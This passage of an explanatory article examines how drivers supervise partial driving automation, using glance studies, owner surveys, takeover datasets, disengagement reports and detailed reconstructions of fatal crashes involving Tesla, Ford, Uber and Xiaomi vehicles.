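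Drivers can learn to satisfy the camera too. Pnina Gershon, who worked on both field trials, uses the term "check behaviors" for actions that satisfy the monitoring without restoring the driver's attention. In the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), she gives the example of a driver who looks up just long enough to avoid an alert. This is still better than nudging the wheel, because a driver who looks up might notice a stopped lorry, but several short glances don't give the same understanding of the traffic as one long look.

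### Where drivers look with Autopilot and Super Cruise

In other studies, MIT researchers filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot in ordinary highway driving. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves, without an emergency. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances downwards or to the centre of the dashboard lasted more than 2 seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving, according to the Cars.com report *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 m in 2 seconds. Drivers didn't make up for the longer glances by looking at the road for longer in between.

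*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners through drives with Autopilot and found that their attention didn't fade the longer it was on. They took their hands off the wheel more and looked down more as soon as they switched it on, and kept doing so until they were about to switch it off. Mackworth's radar watchers got worse over many minutes, whereas these owners seem to have changed how they drove immediately. Fatigue can't explain such an immediate change, though it may still make matters worse on a long drive.

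MIT also lent 14 people a Cadillac with the hands-free Super Cruise for a month each. In the 10 seconds before the system asked them to take over, they had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time, but about 80% of their glances were still at the road. The Tesla drivers were about as attentive just before a reminder, though the two studies filmed different moments and coded glances slightly differently. Super Cruise drivers took control back far more often than Gershon had expected, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). Gershon had expected them to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway.

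Newer cars can record drivers' glances automatically, so nobody has to code them from video. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses a year of eye-tracking data sent over the air by more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, with lane centring on and off. The data contain nothing about the driver or the surroundings, so researchers can't tell whether someone looked down for longer because the road was empty. Many of the trips were company tests or employees' commutes.

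### What owners say they do

Surveys cover more people and makes of car. For its 2022 report, IIHS asked about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems, what they did with the automation on. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

In the survey answers reproduced in Newsio (2022), 46% of Autopilot users said they more often took their hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds when the system was on. The figure was 35% for Super Cruise, which didn't require hands on the wheel, and 6% for ProPILOT Assist, which did, as did Autopilot. A hands-on rule therefore doesn't produce the same behaviour in every car. IIHS suggests that design and marketing play a part, since Nissan's name for its system suggests assistance and Cadillac's advertisements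 showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners under 35.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on a later survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems, which respond differently when the driver steers. Ford's BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist let the driver move the car within its lane and keep helping, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering when the driver steers, and Autopilot then stays off until the driver reactivates it. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car like their own and said what they would do.

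On an empty road, both sets of owners were about equally likely to say they would have a hand on the wheel. But when the car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer with its wheels on the lane line, fewer owners of cars with cooperative steering said they would leave the wheel alone. They were 40% less likely to give this answer than the other owners, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they will have to reactivate the system every time.

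Each set included one hands-free system and one hands-on system, which helps balance the comparison, but it still compares people who chose different cars. Most owners believed that their system kept helping when they steered, even if it didn't. Since many of them were wrong about how their system works, if the design affects what they do, it must be through habit.

Survey answers like these are weaker evidence than video. Someone watching a pickup weave on a computer screen is in no danger, has nothing else to do and can guess which answer sounds responsible. People also misremember what they do or misunderstand the question. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the 2022 survey reported that their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart, but some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. In Newsio's table, 10% of Autopilot users said they slept more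 often with the system on. Some of these answers may be true, as videos of sleeping drivers suggest, but they came from only about 20 people in a group of about 200, so a few careless answers would noticeably change the percentage.

Survey answers are more convincing when they reflect badly on the people giving them, or when video supports them. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) combined a survey with a naturalistic driving study. Drivers reported doing more activities unrelated to driving as they gained experience with the automation, which was consistent with the naturalistic results. But they also said they used the automation less where the road was riskier.

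### From distraction to crashes

If drivers tend to make phone calls and eat on easy stretches of road, and use the automation on the same stretches, distraction and automation use will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only motorway-type driving, but an empty motorway is still easier than a crowded one. Drivers might also switch the automation on because they want to answer a message. The automation would then make the distraction possible, or perhaps make an existing distraction less dangerous.

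Some evidence suggests that drivers don't always relax when the automation is on. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and others in which people drove partly automated cars for six weeks and then repeated a test route. Their mental workload was higher with the automation on than when they drove manually. Supervising a car can evidently be hard work for some drivers, at least when they know they are being tested.

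The participants in the field trials were volunteers who knew they were being filmed. They may have behaved better than usual, at least at first, so part of the increase over a month could come from forgetting the cameras. If so, the later weeks are a better guide to ordinary driving than the first. The trials are also small and getting old. The Volvo footage dates from 2016 to 2019, and the Tesla software from 2021 and 2022.

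Newer systems still need supervision. The US motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested several in heavy traffic and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average, most often a poor response to another car cutting in. The driver had to intervene in 85% of these events. A driver who looks down for long in such traffic will sometimes be looking down when they need to intervene.

IIHS's *Distracted driving* notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many crashes distracted drivers cause. Naturalistic studies consistently link texting and otherwise handling a phone to a higher risk, but the evidence on talking is mixed. These findings come mainly from people driving manually. A car that keeps its lane and its distance should make a given glance at a phone less dangerous, but it may also encourage more and longer glances. The field trials are far too small to show which effect is larger.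 Work Truck's *New Study Casts Doubt on Safety Benefits of Partial Automation in Vehicles* (2024) reports that crash records and insurance data offer little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

Public statements are sometimes firmer than this. In March 2026 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, told a hearing on two fatal crashes that drivers using automation are much more likely than others to focus on their phones or the car's screen, according to the Associated Press's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026). Group C in the Volvo trial fits her claim, but in the second fortnight group B used electronics less with Pilot Assist than without it.

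The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a much larger study, under way with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months. The study will examine crashes, near-crashes, side tasks and drowsiness, and whether people switch the automation on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting sleepy.

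## Takeovers recorded in everyday traffic

Drivers initiate most takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), yet most research has dealt with takeovers that the system requests. A driver who wants the next exit, or thinks the car is slowing too late, presses the brake or turns the wheel, and the automation switches off. There is no takeover request, so researchers can't time the driver's response from one.

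### Why drivers take over

In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) grouped 739 takeovers by how the car moved in the 10 seconds after the automation switched off. The takeovers came from MIT's recordings of eight men using Super Cruise and eight using Autopilot. In 467 cases (63%), the car carried on at about 63 mph with little braking or steering. In another 171, the driver slowed down markedly, and most of the rest happened in slow traffic. Among takeovers with location data, about two in five came within a minute of the car leaving the main road.

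Drivers also take over for other reasons unrelated to danger. Yang and colleagues summarise interviews in which Tesla drivers described switching Autopilot off because it was stuck behind a slow vehicle or braked harshly, or because they thought it unsuited to a bend or a hill. Sometimes they couldn't say why.

Takeover requests occur at Level 2, but they may not coincide with the dangerous moments. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) followed 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks. Together they drove 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automation on. Across all their driving, including manual driving, they had five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, none of which was associated with a request to intervene.

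### Timing from the switch-off

When there is no takeover request, researchers usually use the moment when the car's log changes from automation on to automation off as their reference point. Wang and Zhou built their dataset, ADAS-TO, around that moment, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from a device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that owners can add to their cars. In about two thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was in control and the device only recorded. In the rest, openpilot controlled the car.

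Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the switch-off in the middle, and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and the car ahead. Wang and Zhou sorted the clips by what the driver was doing.

| Situation | Clips |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane or following another car | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
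| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

Three fifths of the takeovers were therefore for a turn, a stop or a lane change. Wang and Zhou excluded these, since braking for a red light shows little about how drivers respond when the automation gets something wrong. After a final manual review, they kept 6,206 takeovers from the first group. The sorting involved judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

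For each takeover that involved braking or steering, the researchers subtracted the time of the driver's first action from the time the automation switched off. In 65.6% of these takeovers, the driver acted before the automation switched off. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 2.4 m.

This figure measures the time from the driver's action to the automation switching off, so it leaves out the time the driver took to react. Suppose a driver sees brake lights ahead, waits 2 seconds to find out whether their own car will slow down, and then brakes. The automation switches off 0.08 seconds later. In a simulator, with a takeover request at the moment the brake lights came on, the same driver would have a takeover time of 2 seconds. The log contains only the last 0.08 seconds, which mostly reflect how quickly the car registers the pedal and releases control. Comparing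 0.08 seconds with the 2.72-second average from simulators therefore doesn't show that drivers react faster on real roads.

The figure also depends on the car. Pressing the accelerator ends the automation in some models and temporarily overrides it in others, so Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of the calculation. A driver who cancels with a button may not use the pedals or the wheel.

### The gap often keeps closing

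In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The share was almost the same (78.4%) in the 994 cases where the recorder tracked the same vehicle throughout the five seconds, so the result does not come from the recorder switching to another vehicle.

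When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This figure comes from a curve averaged over many takeovers, so it is not a reaction time. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead were resolved within 2.1 seconds, and about three quarters within five. They counted a case as resolved when the car had stopped closing, or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. The estimate is uncertain because the recorder lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 cases, and nobody knows how those ended.

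The 78.5% doesn't show that drivers make things worse by taking over. Wang and Zhou chose cases in which the gap was shrinking when the automation switched off, and in such cases the time to collision normally keeps falling until somebody brakes hard enough. They also say they cannot tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. For carmakers and anyone who scores takeovers, the practical lesson is that a driver who has just braked may still need help, for instance from a system that adds braking force when the driver brakes too weakly.

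### How hard the driver has to brake

A short calculation shows why the time to collision can keep falling after a driver has started to brake. Let *s* be the gap and *c* the speed at which it is closing, so that the time to collision is *s* ÷ *c*. Let *b* be the relative deceleration, meaning how much harder the driver's car is braking than the vehicle ahead. The gap shrinks at the rate *c*, and the closing speed falls at the rate *b*. Differentiating *s* ÷ *c* then gives the relation in Wang and Zhou's paper:

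rate of change of time to collision = −1 + *s* × *b* ÷ *c*²

If nobody brakes, *b* is zero and the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when *b* is greater than *c*² ÷ *s*. With a gap of 30 m closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 6 seconds and the threshold is

5² ÷ 30 ≈ 0.83 m/s².

This is gentle braking, but the driver must add it to any braking by the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is braking at 2 m/s², the driver must brake at more than 2.83 m/s². Delay also raises the threshold. After two more seconds of closing at 5 m/s, the gap is 20 m and the threshold is 1.25 m/s².

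The time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. Avoiding one takes a steady relative deceleration of *c*² ÷ 2*s*, which is half the threshold, or 0.42 m/s² in the example. If the driver brakes at 0.6 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision falls from 6 seconds to about 5.5 over the next 2.8 seconds. It then rises, and the gap stops shrinking at 9 m. Many of the takeovers in the 78.5% may have been as mild as this. Among all the takeovers with a measurable closing gap, the lowest time to collision had a median of 12.8 seconds before the switch-off and 8.7 seconds after it, neither of which is an emergency.

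Some takeovers were emergencies. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers picked out for signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a time to collision under 2 seconds. The most common situation, with 323 cases, was a car closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. In 40% of these, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video, but the logged data showed it late, wrongly or not at all. The car may have failed to detect it, but the fault could also lie in the recording, because the logs don't include what the factory systems were tracking internally.

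### What makes a driver step in

One cue that drivers may respond to, as in the Volvo experiments, is looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in their field of view. Wang and Zhou calculate it as the closing speed divided by the gap, the inverse of time to collision. They fitted a standard car-following formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Leaving out a short delay, the result was

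braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming.

For a car travelling at 25 m/s in the earlier example, the formula gives about 2.7 m/s², more than three times the threshold at which the time to collision starts to rise.

The researchers then applied this formula to the period before the takeover. For each moment with the automation on, they calculated how the fitted driver would have braked over the previous second and compared the resulting looming with the actual looming. When the actual looming was higher by 0.01 per second, the odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. At a gap of 30 m, a difference of 0.01 per second means the car was closing 0.3 m/s faster than it would have with the fitted driver.

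The new measure adds little to the model's predictions, although it makes sense that drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would have. Given one quarter-second that ended in a switch-off and one that did not, the model gave the first a higher risk 75.6% of the time without the measure and 76.5% with it.

A second dataset from the same laboratory suggests that a driver's decision to take over leaves few traces before the driver moves. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a range of models to predict takeovers up to three seconds ahead, using recordings that included cabin and road video. When the models had pedal and steering data, their best precision score was 0.51, against 0.12 for guessing. The researchers then removed those signals and cut off each recording at least a second before the driver acted. The best score fell to 0.07, against 0.035 for guessing,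 and longer recordings and larger models did not help. If this is right, ordinary cameras and vehicle data cannot supply the missing starting point for timing a takeover. The researchers suggest that precise eye-tracking or bodily signals might do better.

BATON also gives a rough idea of how often drivers end the automation themselves. In 92.5% of 1,787 takeovers, the driver had braked, accelerated or steered within the previous three seconds. The researchers attribute the rest to the system, but in some of those the driver may have pressed the cancel button. The data also don't show whether any drivers in the 92.5% were responding to a warning.

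### Professional test drivers

Companies that test automated driving systems employ test drivers who are trained to take over and paid to watch, so these drivers' reaction times should be close to the best that supervision can achieve. Since 2014, California has required the companies to report every year on "disengagements", the times when a test driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern.

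The early reports included reaction times. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first set, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times, while other companies wrote things like "< 1 sec".

| | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| System failures with a reaction time | 165 | 487 |
| Mean reaction time | 0.83 s | 0.84 s |
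| Standard deviation | 0.53 s | 0.90 s |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 1.1 | 980 |

The clock started when the car alerted the driver and stopped when the driver had control. These times are therefore more comparable to simulator takeover times than the ADAS-TO figure is, but the drivers were already watching the road and had been told to take over as often as they felt necessary. Google's drivers had also practised on a course with a rain simulator and other hazards. Mercedes-Benz's drivers took over about once a mile, so an alert is unlikely to have surprised them. Nearly all of the 652 failures happened on city streets, and only 13 happened on highways.

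The average also includes some slow responses. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Since reaction times cannot be negative, this implies that a few drivers took several times as long as the rest.

Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to growing trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and the software was changing over the same months. Trained supervisors can stop watching, as one did before Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, but these correlations are weak evidence that supervisors generally become less attentive over time.

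Later figures are scarce. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that reaction times appear only in the reports for 2015 to 2017, and that several analyses of them found averages between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Because the averages vary this much, 0.83 seconds is not a safe figure to assume, even for professional drivers.

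California's reports have other gaps. The state's definition of a disengagement, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covers only technical failures and cases where safety required the driver to take over, and companies decide which cases qualify. Yet according to an earlier study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, out of discomfort or as a precaution. Google replayed its 69 reported driver-initiated takeovers in a simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't intervened. Nobody has done the same check for ordinary drivers' takeovers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that drivers differ in how readily they intervene, and that the reports don't break down the miles by type of road. A company can therefore lower its disengagement rate by choosing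 easier roads or drivers who are slower to intervene.

The reports also leave out Level 2 systems, testing on private roads or in other states, and robotaxi services that already have a deployment permit, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and in February 2026 it proposed replacing them. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the rules it adopted in April, which focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These should be better measures of how the cars perform, but they won't show how fast a supervisor responds.

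### Missing drivers and missing takeovers

The drivers in ADAS-TO and BATON chose to fit a recording device to their cars and share the recordings. They are probably more interested in driving automation than most owners, and may understand its limits better. A few drivers also supply much of the data. In the part of BATON used for testing models, five of the 150 drivers account for 31% of the hours, while 80 contributed less than half an hour each.

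The cars also use different driving systems. Takeovers from openpilot and from a factory system may differ because the two systems brake differently, switch off under different conditions, or attract different buyers. In BATON, by contrast, 96% of transitions come from one combination, openpilot steering with the car's own cruise control, so its results may not apply to other systems.

ADAS-TO has no camera facing the driver. When the gap kept closing after a takeover, the researchers can't tell whether the driver had been watching the traffic or had just looked up from a phone, or whether their hands were on the wheel. The dataset therefore can't help decide whether drivers should have to hold the wheel. MIT's month-long Super Cruise trial, which did film the cabin, offers a little evidence. After the system stopped and asked them to steer, drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4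 seconds to do so, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. But drivers chose when to hold the wheel, and may have done so when they were more alert or expected trouble.

The most serious gap in ADAS-TO is drivers who should have taken over but didn't. About half of the drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track made no attempt to steer round it. On a public road, a driver like that would appear in the dataset only if something else, such as the crash itself, switched the automation off. The dataset also leaves out the far more numerous occasions when a driver looked away and the car drove on safely. Without these cases, researchers can describe how people take over, but they can't calculate how often someone who needed to take over failed to do so.

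## Crash investigations and what the car's records show

Some crash investigations involve drivers who should have taken over but didn't. Investigators usually have to piece together what happened from several records, some of which only the manufacturer can read.

### What a car records

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the module that fires the airbags. When the car's speed changes suddenly, the recorder saves the last few seconds of data on speed, the pedals and the seat belts. US rules require only 5 seconds of data from before the crash, sampled twice a second, and do not require manufacturers to record whether driver assistance was on.

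Many manufacturers record more than this. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise. The two cars ran the same software but left different records.

| Record | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
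| Airbag module (speed, pedals, steering) | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| Driver-monitoring module (gaze, one photograph of the driver) | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| BlueCruise module (objects detected, road images, warnings) | Nothing | Last 2 s |
| Data sent to Ford every second on mapped roads | Ended 5 min 30 s before impact | Ended the night before |
| Data sent to Ford when the monitoring status changed | Ended 6 s before impact | Ended 23 s before impact |

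Police downloaded the airbag modules themselves, but the NTSB needed Ford to decrypt the other two. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might explain why the BlueCruise module in San Antonio recorded nothing. The NTSB has recommended that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, require all new cars with partial automation to record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and any faults.

Level 3 cars approved under UN Regulation 157 must also carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs the date and time whenever the automated driving system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, begins an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre, or has a severe failure. It logs these events even when there is no crash, so it can also help establish whether the person or the system was driving when a camera caught the car speeding. But it doesn't store speed or video, so crash investigators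 still need the event data recorder.

A manufacturer's own logs can be much more detailed. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for timelines of alleged traffic violations by its Full Self-Driving system (FSD), each starting 30 seconds before the violation. The timelines had to show whether FSD was on, how it classified the driver's attention, whether it detected hands on the wheel, what alerts it gave and what the driver did with the controls.

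### The Harris County crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, in Harris County, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. Tesla's vice-president of AI and software, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. No investigator had confirmed either account at that point.

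According to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver, who was delivering food, said he last remembered being on a highway in full self-driving mode and then "passed out". The downloaded data showed that someone had pressed the accelerator just before the crash and that the car had rolled through a stop sign. Within six seconds the pedal was fully down and the car was traveling at 73 mph. Nobody touched the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault.

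The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account published on 15 July, confirms that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street had a 30 mph limit. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) said the finding suggested that the software was not to blame.

The driver was therefore right that he had switched FSD on, but he didn't mention the pedal, which explains the speed. A police officer who recorded only "self-driving: yes" would have missed the pedal too, and it was the most important fact about the crash.

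The data do not show why he pressed the pedal. Fainting with a foot on the accelerator can produce the same reading as pressing it deliberately. According to the court records, he tested negative for a seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol and street drugs, but these results don't rule out every kind of blackout. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which might suggest a motive for overriding the system but don't prove that he meant to do so that evening. Cabin video, if the car saved any, might show whether he was awake.

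Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in early July, and Avila's family sued him and Tesla. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account.

### Four crashes, second by second

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The federal investigation found that the car, travelling at about 44 mph, first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms.

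The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Cabin video showed that the operator had been looking down for most of the last 6 seconds and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automation, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. At 39 mph, the car travelled about 35 cm under manual control before it hit her.

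In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the road in Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. He had last used the controls less than two minutes earlier, to set the cruise speed to 74 mph. NHTSA estimated that the trailer should have been visible for at least 7 seconds before the crash, during which the car travelled about 230 m. Neither the driver nor the car braked. NHTSA noted in 2017 that similar crashes usually left less than 3 seconds to respond, and called distractions of more than 7 seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It closed its investigation without finding a defect.

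In San Antonio, Texas, in 2024, one of the two Fords that the NTSB investigated was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway at night, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda had stopped in its lane, and the car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid it. At 29 and 8 seconds before impact, the Ford warned its driver to look at the road. In the last 5 seconds, during which the car covered 167 m, he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and its driver died.

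The Ford gave no further warning because a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset its 5-second distraction timer. The monitoring software rated the driver as attentive during those last 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but the gaze data contradict both his account and the software's rating.

In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the gaze data were misleading. They showed the driver looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds, but a photograph taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object near the top of the wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road beyond it. The car's sensors reported the stationary car ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact.

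**Anhui, China, 2025.** On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance when it reached roadworks that closed its side of the expressway. According to the timeline Xiaomi published, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow at 22:44:24. The driver took over about a second later, braking and turning the wheel. The car hit a concrete barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. Its last recorded speed before the impact was about 97 km/h. All three people in the car died.

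The interval between the warning and the impact was therefore 2 to 4 seconds. This driver responded faster than the average driver in Gold's simulator, who took about 2 seconds to brake when given 5 seconds to take over. But a car at 116 km/h covers 64 m in 2 seconds, and it would take about 74 m to stop even if the driver braked hard, at 7 m/s², as soon as the warning came. If the interval was close to 2 seconds, the warning came too late for any driver to stop in time.

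### Counting crashes after a last-second takeover

In both Tempe and Anhui, a person had taken control before the impact. Counting only crashes with the automation on at impact would attribute both to manual driving. It would also leave out many of the crashes that matter most, because drivers are most likely to grab the wheel during the most alarming failures.

Regulators and companies therefore count back from the impact. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. According to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla's own safety statistics attribute a crash to FSD only if it was on at impact or within the previous 5 seconds. The table applies each rule to the two real crashes and to two invented ones. (The order itself covered neither real crash,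 since one happened before it existed and the other in China.)

| Crash | Automation ended | On at impact | 5-second rule | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 0.02 s before | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Anhui | 1–3 s before | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Invented: the car swerves, the driver takes over and loses control | 8 s before | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
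| Invented: the driver takes a motorway exit and another car hits them at the junction | 25 s before | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |

The 5-second rule excludes the swerve, while the 30-second rule includes a crash unrelated to the automation. The wider window is better for a regulator looking for defects, because investigators can remove irrelevant crashes later but cannot examine ones they never hear about. A company comparing crash rates has more reason to prefer a narrow window, provided it applies the same rule when it claims that its system is safer than human drivers. Under either rule, the automation did not necessarily cause every crash within the window.

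The order also depends on manufacturers finding out about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Tesla receives crash data over the mobile network, but mostly when an airbag or similar device has fired, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. In a severe crash, the car may lose its antenna before it can send anything.

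Even when a company files a report, the public may learn little from it. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal New Jersey crash for which Tesla reported its driver assistance as engaged but redacted the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found similar gaps in federal records in November. The word "engaged" alone doesn't show whether the system steered the car into oncoming traffic or the driver had overridden the system, as in Harris County.

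### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. For 446 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2022, analysts used video, event recorders and logs where they could. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

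The analysts set aside 377 of the 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or not relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, for example on wet roads.

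In 109 of the frontal crashes, the evidence was good enough to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5–10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2–5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

Five seconds is usually enough for an attentive driver to stop for a hazard. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a stationary hazard that comes into view 5 seconds ahead is 150 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 64 m, which leaves 86 m, or 2.9 seconds, for the driver to notice the hazard and press the brake. With only 2 seconds, the hazard is 60 m away and the car can't stop in time. But a driver who brakes after 1 second would hit it at about 22 m/s instead of 30, with a little over half the car's original kinetic energy.

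Most of the drivers did not use this time. In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered less than a second before impact or not at all. They had nevertheless met Tesla's requirements for driver engagement at the time. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with loose limits on where and how they could use the system.

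In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automated steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, and the car then drifted out of its lane at speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely and found that 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. If the other 12 happened later, a 5-second rule would leave out about a fifth of the 55.

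In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to add controls and warnings through a software update. By January 2026, 98.8% of those cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had it (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The inquiry appears to still be open.

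### The FSD investigations

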